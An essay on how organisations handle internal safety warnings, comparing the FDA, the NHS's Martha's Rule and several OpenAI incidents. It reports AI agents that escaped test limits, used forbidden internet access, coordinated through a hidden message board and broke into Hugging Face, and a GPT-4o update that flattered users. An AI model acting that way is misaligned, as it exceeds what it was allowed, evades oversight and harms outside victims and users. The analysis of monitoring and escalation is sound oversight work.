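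Vioxx is a less clear example than its reputation suggests. In 2001 the safety office examined reports of heart problems in people taking it and concluded that they couldn't establish the cause, because many arthritis patients are old and old people often have heart disease. Stronger evidence came from the manufacturer's own trial, in which more patients had heart attacks on Vioxx than on the painkiller naproxen. The FDA later added this to the label. The safety office probably wouldn't have stopped sales based on its 2001 analysis alone, even if it had been able to. It needed better data, and the FDA had no general power to make a company run a safety study of a drug already on the market.

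Many warnings got no answer. Safety staff told GAO that their reports fell into a "black hole", and the director of the approving office conceded that staff there probably didn't explain why they had rejected a recommendation. The safety office was partly to blame, because it kept no record of its recommendations or what happened to them. When GAO asked for a summary of its 2004 recommendations, the office couldn't provide one.

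The old banking guidance's test of influence is whether reviews change anything, which is hard to judge without a record of recommendations. An AI company could keep a shared list of every warning, with the monitor's recommended action, the reply and the date. If the monitor made 30 recommendations in a year and the shipping team accepted two, the directors would at least know to ask why.

The FDA also had trouble making drug companies act. It could withdraw its approval of a drug but rarely did, and it generally had to negotiate milder measures, such as a new label. Manufacturers themselves withdrew all ten drugs that left the market for safety reasons between 2000 and GAO's report. The milder measures often didn't work. The FDA changed the label of Propulsid, a heartburn drug with dangerous effects on the heart, several times, but researchers who compared prescriptions before and after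 a 1998 change found no significant fall in the share of users who should never have received the drug. A company that responds to the chatbot's fault by adding a line about seeing a doctor should check whether users follow that advice.

GAO examined only four drugs, all with serious problems, and warned that they don't represent the FDA's decisions in general. Staff in both offices said they agreed most of the time. The cases are still useful because a monitor needs influence mainly when people disagree with her.

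### What the FDA and Congress changed

In the spring of 2005 the FDA created a Drug Safety Oversight Board to advise the head of its drug centre. Both offices had seats, but members who had worked on a drug's approval or its safety review could not vote on that drug. GAO thought the board might help with the most important decisions, but the board didn't fix the missing record of recommendations. The FDA also had procedures for settling internal disputes, but nobody had used them, and GAO thought staff might not see them as independent enough.

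The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, went further in 2006 and recommended giving the two offices joint authority over safety decisions after approval. If both offices must agree before the FDA acts against a drug, the safety office gains very little, because the approving office can still refuse. But if both must agree for the drug to stay on sale, the safety office gains a veto. Any AI company that promises its monitors a joint decision should specify which of these it means.

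Crosse, GAO's director for health care, told a House subcommittee in March 2007 that the FDA still had shortcomings to address (*Drug Safety*, 2007), and repeated in May that it needed to do more. Later that year Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which let the agency require safety studies and label changes after a drug was approved. GAO had suggested much the same authority for studies. These powers belong to the agency as a whole, so they helped the FDA in its dealings with drug companies more than they helped the safety office in its dealings with colleagues.

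The same distinction applies to AI. A law that lets a regulator order a company to restrict a model would strengthen outside monitoring, but it might not help an analyst inside the company or a junior official at the regulator whose colleagues had cleared the model for release.

### A second team on request

In 2021 a 13-year-old girl, Martha Mills, injured her pancreas in a fall from her bike. While the hospital was treating the injury, she developed sepsis and died (NHS England, *Martha’s Rule rolled out to all acute hospitals*, 2025). BBC News' *Martha's rule rolled out to all acute hospitals in England* describes serious failings in her care, and her parents campaigned for a way to get an urgent second opinion.

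Under Martha's Rule, patients, families and staff can call a helpline and ask a different clinical team to review a patient who seems to be getting worse. The caller doesn't need a diagnosis and doesn't have to persuade the doctor whose judgment is in question. NHS England started with 143 pilot sites in May 2024, and in September 2025 it announced that all 210 acute inpatient sites would offer the service.

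NHS England (2026) gives these figures for the first 18 months:

| | Number | Per 100 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 12,301 | 100 |
| Calls that helped to identify a rapidly worsening patient | 4,047 | 33 |
| Patients whose treatment changed as a result | 2,310 | 19 |
| Of these, urgent transfers to a higher level of care | 524 | 4 |

Two thirds of the calls, then, did not reveal a rapidly worsening patient. That is acceptable, because a false alarm leads only to a review. If hospitals accepted only calls that were probably right, they would have to discourage families from calling, since families can't easily tell a dangerous symptom from one that is frightening but harmless.

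Staff were right more often than other callers. The Independent's *The ‘life-saving’ impact Martha’s Rule is having in NHS hospitals* (2026) reports that staff made more than 1,500 of the calls, and that over 1,000 of those found a worsening patient. That is about two thirds, against roughly 28% for everyone else. But the other callers made so many more calls that theirs found about 3,000 worsening patients, about three quarters of the total. This is some reason to take the sister's support form seriously, even though an engineer's warning would be more likely to be right.

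These figures don't measure how many lives the rule has saved. NHS England calls the transfers potentially life-saving, and a BBC headline reported an earlier count of 241 such interventions as hundreds of lives saved. Some of those patients would have received the same treatment an hour later when a nurse next checked on them, some might have recovered without it, and others may have died despite the transfer. To estimate the effect, researchers would need to know what happened to similar patients in hospitals without the rule.

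Because the rule was introduced gradually, 143 sites had it for more than a year while 67 didn't, so researchers could compare how deaths and cardiac arrests changed in each group. The pilot sites may have been better run or keener on the rule, which would bias a simple comparison, but looking at changes over time would remove part of that bias. England's National Institute for Health and Care Research will fund a further national evaluation of patients' outcomes, staffing and resources.

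Healthcare Management's *Martha's Rule 'already saving lives' in NHS hospitals* reports that half of the first 573 calls led to a review for rapid deterioration. By December 2025 the figure had fallen to 34% of 10,119 calls, according to NHS England's *Over 10,000 calls to Martha’s Rule in first 16 months* (2026). People may have begun to call about less obvious cases as word spread, or hospitals may have started to record calls differently. Many patients still can't use the rule because they don't know about it. The Independent cites a report that only about one person in three is familiar with the process.

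Volume would be the main difficulty in copying this at an AI company. The 12,301 calls averaged fewer than five a month for each pilot site. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot has 50 million users and that one in 10,000 of them, or a relative, reports a worrying conversation each month. The company would receive 5,000 reports a month, or about 170 a day. If each review took half an hour, a dozen people working each day could read them all. A company of that size could afford this, though it would also have to deal with pranks and refund requests.

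### Who can pause a model and who can restart it

| | Clinical safety officer | FDA's safety office in 2006 | Martha's Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may raise an alarm | The officer, from the hazard log or an incident | Safety staff, usually after a request from the approving office | Patients, families and staff |
| Who must answer | Senior managers | The approving office, though it often didn't | A different clinical team |
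| How fast | Before launch, if anyone asks the officer | No fixed time; about five months for Bextra's boxed warning | Urgently |
| Who can overrule | Managers, by going ahead without a signature | The approving office | The ward can't block the review, but clinicians decide on treatment |

Of the three, the clinical safety officer has the most formal power and a family that uses Martha's Rule has the least. The family can't order any treatment, but it can make somebody with no stake in the earlier decision come and examine the patient, which is more than the FDA's epidemiologists could do. An AI company could give its monitors this power at almost no risk to its business. If the analyst thought the update was feeding delusions, people from outside the shipping team would have to examine it within, say, four hours.

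A review doesn't protect anyone while it is going on, so the analyst may also need the power to pause the update. How sure should she have to be? Let p be the chance that her warning is right, H the harm that the update does each day if it is, and C the daily cost of a pause, which the company pays whether she is right or not. A pause is worthwhile if

p × H > C, or p > C ÷ H

Suppose the company estimates the harm at $500,000 a day, and going back to the old version costs it $50,000 a day in lost business. She should pause the update if there is more than a 10% chance that she is right. The one-in-three success rate of calls under Martha's Rule would be well above that threshold. If a pause cost $400,000 a day, because the new version did something valuable that the old one couldn't, she would need to be 80% sure.

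This is why the evidence from drugs doesn't apply directly to AI models. Patients who lose a good arthritis drug may have no equivalent, so C is high and the FDA was right to want strong evidence before withdrawing one. Most chatbot users would hardly notice a return to last month's version. The case for letting a monitor act alone is therefore stronger for a chatbot update than for a medicine, if the action is temporary and easy to reverse. OpenAI's rule that staff pause an activity if they can't quickly clear a serious alert follows the same logic.

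A monitor who can pause an update shouldn't also make the final decision about it, because someone who hears about harm all day may come to undervalue the users whom the new version helps. The company could let the analyst pause an update for 72 hours on her own authority. During that time, an executive from outside both teams would hear from her and the engineers, decide whether to restart the update, and write down the reasons. The FDA's rule for its oversight board would be worth copying, so that nobody who had approved the update could take part in that decision.

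If the executive hadn't decided by the end of the 72 hours, the old version would stay. The default would therefore be the cautious option, unlike at the FDA, where the drug remained on sale while the safety office waited for an answer. Under this rule, the shipping team would have a strong interest in getting the executive to read the report.

The shipping team will object that an overcautious monitor could keep interrupting its work. It could fairly ask the company to track how many of her pauses led to a permanent change, but the company shouldn't expect most of them to. With a threshold of 10%, a monitor who was right every time would almost certainly be waiting too long. If the company marked her down for each false alarm, she would learn to wait, much as the auditors Norman and colleagues studied gave lower risk ratings when higher ones felt dangerous to them.

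The chief executive will probably keep the right to overrule everyone, since few companies would give that up. But the company could make overruling a monitor uncomfortable by requiring the chief executive to sign the decision by name and send it to the directors the same day, with the analyst's original memo. The chief executive would then face a little of the personal risk that a clinical safety officer does.

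Pausing a system also requires a safe alternative. A hospital can't switch off its patient records when the officer finds a fault, because doctors would lose sight of allergies and test results. The chatbot company can switch back to the old version within minutes, but only if it keeps that version running and tests it now and then. Keeping a large model ready for millions of users costs money every day, and a shipping team looking for savings may want to retire the old version soon after launch. The team should need the analyst's approval to do that too.

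## Where warnings stopped at AI companies

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update had made the model flatter people and agree with them, and sometimes encourage their doubts, anger or rash plans. OpenAI still had the earlier version, and switching back took about a day. The fault was very like the invented one at the chatbot company, and some of OpenAI's own testers had been uneasy about the update before its release.

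In two other well-documented cases at OpenAI, employees saw a sign of trouble before the harm. OpenAI may not be worse than its competitors at handling warnings. Its failures may be better documented because it runs the most widely used chatbot, journalists watch it closely, and it has published long accounts of some of them.

### Testers' unease about GPT-4o

OpenAI described the release in a post on 2 May 2025. Before an update goes out, staff run standard tests, experienced employees chat with the new version (the company calls this a "vibe check"), and a small share of users try it. The standard tests looked good and the users in the trial seemed to like the update, but some of the experienced employees said its behaviour felt slightly off.

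OpenAI said these testers were mainly concerned about tone and style, and that none of them explicitly reported sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). Staff had discussed that risk for some time, but none of the tests an update had to pass measured it. The New York Times, which spoke to employees for an article that November, described a clearer warning. It reported that the testers belonged to Model Behavior, the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone, and had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

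In both accounts, the warning came from people who worked on the product, and it reached whoever approved the launch. OpenAI hasn't said who that was. They had to weigh the update's good results against a few colleagues' bad feeling about it. They released it, and OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

The updated model passed the user trial, but the trial was unlikely to settle the question because it measured whether users liked a model trained partly to please them. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

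OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. Over the weekend users posted examples of the model's absurd flattery, and by Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

The people running the product noticed the fault after the release and reversed it within days, as supporters of team monitoring would expect. Users annoyed by the flattery helped them. The users it harmed most probably enjoyed it, and without the public mockery the company might have taken much longer to act.

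Before the release, the testers had competence and access but too little influence. Moving them under a chief risk officer wouldn't have given them better evidence, and an executive with many good results can overrule a vague worry from any department. A separate unit might still have helped, because it would have had less reason to treat users' approval as success. It might have insisted on a test for sycophancy, and it might have had the power to delay the launch. The arithmetic for pausing an update applies here too. If a week's delay did a tenth as much harm as a bad release, a bad feeling shared by several experienced testers would probably justify the delay.

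OpenAI's own remedy was to promise to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the user trials look good. This gives the testers more influence without changing whom they work for, if whoever approves the launch keeps that promise.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at the secondary school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025.

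The Wall Street Journal reported later that month what had led to the ban. Over several days the user had described scenes of gun violence, and an automated system flagged the conversations for human review. About a dozen employees discussed what to do. Some read the messages as a sign of possible real violence and wanted the company to tell the Canadian police, but OpenAI's leaders decided against it.

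The company said it contacted the police only when it saw a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, and that the account had not met that standard. It added that reporting people too readily could distress young users and their families and invade their privacy.

Unlike the GPT-4o testers, these reviewers were looking for dangerous customers rather than faults in a model they had built, and nobody has suggested that a launch was at stake. They noticed the sign, at least some of them interpreted it correctly, and they took it to people who could act. Those people applied a rule whose threshold was too high for this case.

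It is hard to say where the threshold for reporting users to the police should have been. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company bans 1,000 accounts a year for violent material and that two of the users are planning an attack. If it reports all 1,000, the police will receive 998 reports about people who were writing fiction, venting or showing off. If reviewers pick out the 50 most worrying accounts to report, and these include one of the two attackers, each report has a 2% chance of being right. That may still be worthwhile, since preventing a massacre matters far more than avoiding 49 unnecessary police visits. But a police visit can go badly, and the company can't undo it as it can undo a pause to a software update. People who fear such a visit may also stop telling a chatbot, or anyone else, about violent thoughts they want help with.

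OpenAI also had only part of the relevant information. Police had already been to the attacker's home over mental-health concerns and had once taken guns from it. A report that looked ambiguous to a reviewer in California might have meant much more to an officer who knew that history. It might also have changed nothing, since the earlier visits hadn't prevented the attack.

The follow-up also failed. The attacker opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after the police released the attacker's name. A ban protects the company from misuse of its product, but if the user comes back under another name, the reviewers lose track of someone they were worried about.

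In a letter to the Canadian government that February, OpenAI said it had loosened its criteria, so that a user no longer had to reveal a target, a method and a time before the company would consider the danger imminent. It said it would have specialists in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases, set up a direct contact with the Canadian police, and look harder for banned users who return. It also said it would have reported the account under the new rules. Altman later apologised to the town.

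A different reporting line probably wouldn't have changed the decision by itself. A risk chief or a board committee applying the same standard to the same messages could easily have reached the same decision. A right like the one in Martha's Rule might have done more. It would have let any one of the dozen employees demand a fresh review by an outside expert on threats, so the minority would not have needed to persuade the leaders first. A law specifying when companies must call the police would also have taken the choice away from people worried about their customers' privacy, though lawmakers would find it just as hard to set the threshold.

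### Hugging Face

The third case began inside OpenAI during training and testing. In July 2026, agents (copies of a model working on tasks by themselves) got around the limits on a security test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They had been exchanging notes through an improvised message board on OpenAI's systems. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

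| Date in 2026 | What people saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI hasn't said |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a test whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Another alert followed an outage | Staff took the affected system offline and rebuilt it; security tests resumed on 7 July |
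| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that unknown AI agents had attacked it between 11 and 13 July | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved | OpenAI called Hugging Face, and the two companies made the connection |

OpenAI hasn't said which team saw the activity in May, more than six weeks before the attack, or whom that team told.

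The responders on 27 June got further and found the test that was causing the alert. They understood that its agents were using the message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists the decision to let the test continue among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The test measured how well models could hack, so an alert about hacking may have looked like the test working as intended.

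By 5 July, two groups at OpenAI had seen the message board, one of them only eight days earlier. Yet the leaders responsible for the response that day didn't know the board existed or why communication between agents mattered. They thought they were dealing with compromised software, and they handled that problem reasonably well. They revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the system and told the software's maker about the flaw. The rebuild happened to erase the message board, but the agents had made a new one by 8 July.

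All three of OpenAI's alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, fell on weekends. OpenAI hasn't said whether that affected its response. Attackers also moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

The problem got worse while the warnings went unaddressed. OpenAI trained the agents behind the attack during the weeks when the message board and the forbidden internet access were available. It later found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more common over the course of a training run that contributed to their model. If the team in May had been able to get that training stopped, the model might never have learned to work this way.

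### How Hugging Face found out first

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, through its own monitoring system, which uses AI to sort through security signals. Its staff closed the routes the agents had used and replaced the stolen credentials. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it still didn't know which model was responsible. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already gone to the local police.

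OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it wrote "in its capacity as a Hugging Face customer". Three days later, OpenAI's staff found the credentials and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had found the name of an OpenAI system in its own investigation. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

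OpenAI might have worked out the connection without the public announcement, because it had found the credentials itself. But it would then have been telling Hugging Face about an attack instead of matching its evidence to an existing investigation. The announcement supports outside monitoring, although the outsider in this case was the victim.

Hugging Face also tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It had to switch to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. Other outsiders may meet the same obstacle. One without those resources would have needed much longer to understand what had happened.

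### Whether another reporting line would have helped

The usual argument for moving monitors away from the shipping team doesn't fit this case well. The people who made the decisions on 27 June and 5 July were responding to security incidents, and OpenAI has given no sign that they were protecting a launch. They may have been reluctant to stop a test because it would have delayed some research, but they had no obvious reason to hide anything.

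The company had the information, but it didn't reach the people who needed it. With a shared list of warnings, which the FDA's safety office also lacked, the leaders on 5 July would have seen two earlier entries about the same message board. They could then have asked why agents were leaving each other notes, as well as how to repair the crashed system. An outside evaluator of the kind OpenAI took on in November might have reacted more strongly to the May sighting, but only if someone had told them about it.

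OpenAI argues that better automatic monitoring would have made a large difference. Before the incident, it already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI says that its current system would have caught the first relevant activity and called the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. That warning would have been valuable, but it is much less notice than the company had, since its employees saw the message board in May.

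OpenAI has been slightly inconsistent about how much blame it accepts. In *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critic on the forum LessWrong points out that the company wrote in its summary that early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but wrote "could have" in the full report. The critic can understand how a company might miss such behaviour, but not how it could see it and carry on.

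No outsider has published an account of what happened to the May warning. OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research work on its premises for a total of six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers 26 June to 13 July and examines the agents' conduct, not how employees handled the warning signs. OpenAI says it is still reviewing its own processes.

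### OpenAI's new escalation rules

OpenAI has since added a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its safety incident plan, covering signs that employees notice as well as automatic alerts. The company says it will define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and how severe each one is. It says it will also specify which teams must join a response, and who can pause an activity, isolate a system, notify affected outsiders or approve a restart. In its August report, the company didn't assign those decisions to particular roles.

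Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule on pausing, an activity that sets off a severe alert can continue only if the alert is conclusively found to be false. OpenAI also wants its monitors to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most severe alerts page people at any hour, and anyone paged can end the experiment. The company is working on a way to stop a test automatically when nobody answers the page.

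The responders on 27 June had no doubt that the activity was real. They had found its source and decided that it could continue. Under the new rule, they would be expected to pause, because the only ground for continuing is that the alert is false. This assumes the alert counted as severe enough, but the case closely matches behaviour OpenAI plans to include in its escalation triggers, such as unauthorised coordination between agents.

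The May sighting is harder to address with a time limit, because an employee who sees something odd must recognise that it is worth reporting before the limit applies. Clearer definitions should help, and so should the new internal process for reporting safety problems that Fried and Sabin described in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026). A company could test this by planting a strange but harmless event in an ordinary test run and checking whether the employees who notice it report it.

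OpenAI has also made stopping a model faster. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output across the company's research computers within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The models also stop if the control system itself fails. This system could matter a great deal when agents work faster than people, but it wouldn't have helped on 27 June, because nobody decided to intervene.

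These rules mostly concern training and testing. OpenAI said in November that it now monitors its models in most internal and external uses, and in every internal use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). It hasn't announced a 30-minute rule for a chatbot that customers already use. Such a rule would help the man who thinks his neighbours can hear his thoughts, although "conclusively false" may be too strict a test for forty ambiguous conversations.

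### Three dismissals

Someone has to raise a warning before any procedure can deal with it. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company and the researchers disagree about why.

The researchers made the dispute public on 8 October by posting a letter they had sent to OpenAI's leaders and safety oversight groups. OpenAI replied the next day that it had dismissed them after an investigation found that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It didn't say what the information was or who had received it.

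Korbak says he was told the reason for his firing was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and he got no further details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni had been working with other companies to keep it possible to monitor AI systems. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

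Both sides could be partly right. A company that lets outsiders in has to control what they learn, and an employee can break a reasonable rule while doing useful safety work. But a company can enforce a vague rule more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which happened without seeing the rule, the material, and how the company treated other employees who shared similar material. One of the oversight groups that received the letter could review all three and publish a short finding without revealing secrets.

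The dismissals affect other employees regardless of who is right. The researchers wrote that they feared the way OpenAI had talked about their dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety. An engineer who wants to tell METR about something strange now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute over sensitive information. She may not know what they did wrong, so the easiest way to stay safe is to say less. The auditors whom Norman and colleagues studied lowered their risk ratings in response to a milder threat.

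OpenAI could reduce this fear with little effort by telling staff in writing what they may discuss with an evaluator, and by naming someone who can approve anything else within a day. An employee who followed that process would have a record to defend herself with. If an employee's job includes talking to evaluators, someone outside her chain of command should also have to approve her dismissal. OpenAI may already do some of this, but it hasn't published the policies that it says the three researchers broke.

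### Staff protections in California

California's SB 53, which also requires incident reports, protects employees of companies that develop the most advanced models if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish these employees for reporting certain dangers or use a contract to stop them from doing so. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager with authority over the employee, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

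The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53. If she sues and shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons. This demanding standard helps employees because the company holds most of the evidence about its motives.

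Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give each person who makes a report monthly updates on its status. At least once a quarter, they must share reports and the company's responses with officers and directors, except that no report goes to an officer or director accused in it.

Both duties address problems that other industries have had. The FDA's safety staff complained that their reports went into a black hole, and a monthly reply would have shown them whether that was true. At Wells Fargo, hundreds of employees' complaints did not give directors a clear picture of the problem. Directors who receive the reports themselves every quarter are more likely to see a pattern, though a quarter is a long time when companies release models every few months.

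SB 53's protections are narrow. The list of people to whom an employee may safely report doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR, so the law might not help someone who lost her job for talking to one. It probably wouldn't protect the chatbot company's analyst either, because a model that feeds delusions can ruin lives without coming near the law's definition of a catastrophic risk. She could use the law only if the company had broken one of the law's other rules, for example by failing to follow its own published safety framework.

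Anonymity also has limits. If only four people know that the engineers changed the reward, and one of them reports it, her manager has a one-in-four chance of guessing who it was, and a better chance if he remembers who complained at the last meeting. The channel protects people least when few others know what they are reporting, which is often the case with early warnings. The rule against retaliation therefore matters more to someone giving one than the anonymous form does.

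### Warnings that worked

When a company acts on a warning, the harm often never happens and nobody writes about it, so the public sees a very unrepresentative sample. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company receives 200 serious warnings in a year, acts properly on 190 and ignores 10. Five of the ignored warnings lead to public scandals, and the company publicizes two of the warnings it acted on. An outsider would count seven warnings, five of them ignored, and conclude that the company ignores 71% of serious warnings, when it actually ignores 5%.

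Hindsight is also a problem, because investigators who look for warning signs after a disaster usually find some. OpenAI's reviewers saw the Tumbler Ridge attacker's messages among many other violent conversations, most of which presumably led to nothing. On the day of the decision, nobody knew which account would matter. The three OpenAI cases can therefore show how a warning gets lost, but not how often this happens or whether companies lose fewer warnings under one kind of reporting line than another.

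Companies may also disclose more once a competitor has had to. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios. Without the attack, the public might have learned of these incidents much later.

Better figures may come. OpenAI has promised to keep publishing misalignment reports under its September framework. These make it possible to learn from cases that didn't end in a scandal, though the company still chooses which cases to include. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymised annual report on employees' disclosures under SB 53. The most useful figures would be how many serious warnings were raised inside each company and how many led to a change, but no company has published these.

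A few warnings that companies heeded have become public. The day before it admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI described another incident, in which an unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI paused the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. The warning came too late to prevent the post, but somebody noticed it and the company acted on it. OpenAI also heeded a warning when it held back Astra in August, a more expensive decision.

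The alert of 19 July may be the most instructive because it closely resembles the one of 27 June. Both came from a security tool and led responders to the same security test. On-call staff let the test run in June, but in July OpenAI began stopping it on the day of the alert. OpenAI hasn't reported any change between those dates in who its security staff answered to. By 19 July, however, stopping a test no longer looked like an overreaction, because the staff had already dealt with one outage, the agents had got much further into the company's own systems, and Hugging Face had just announced a break-in by AI agents that nobody could identify.
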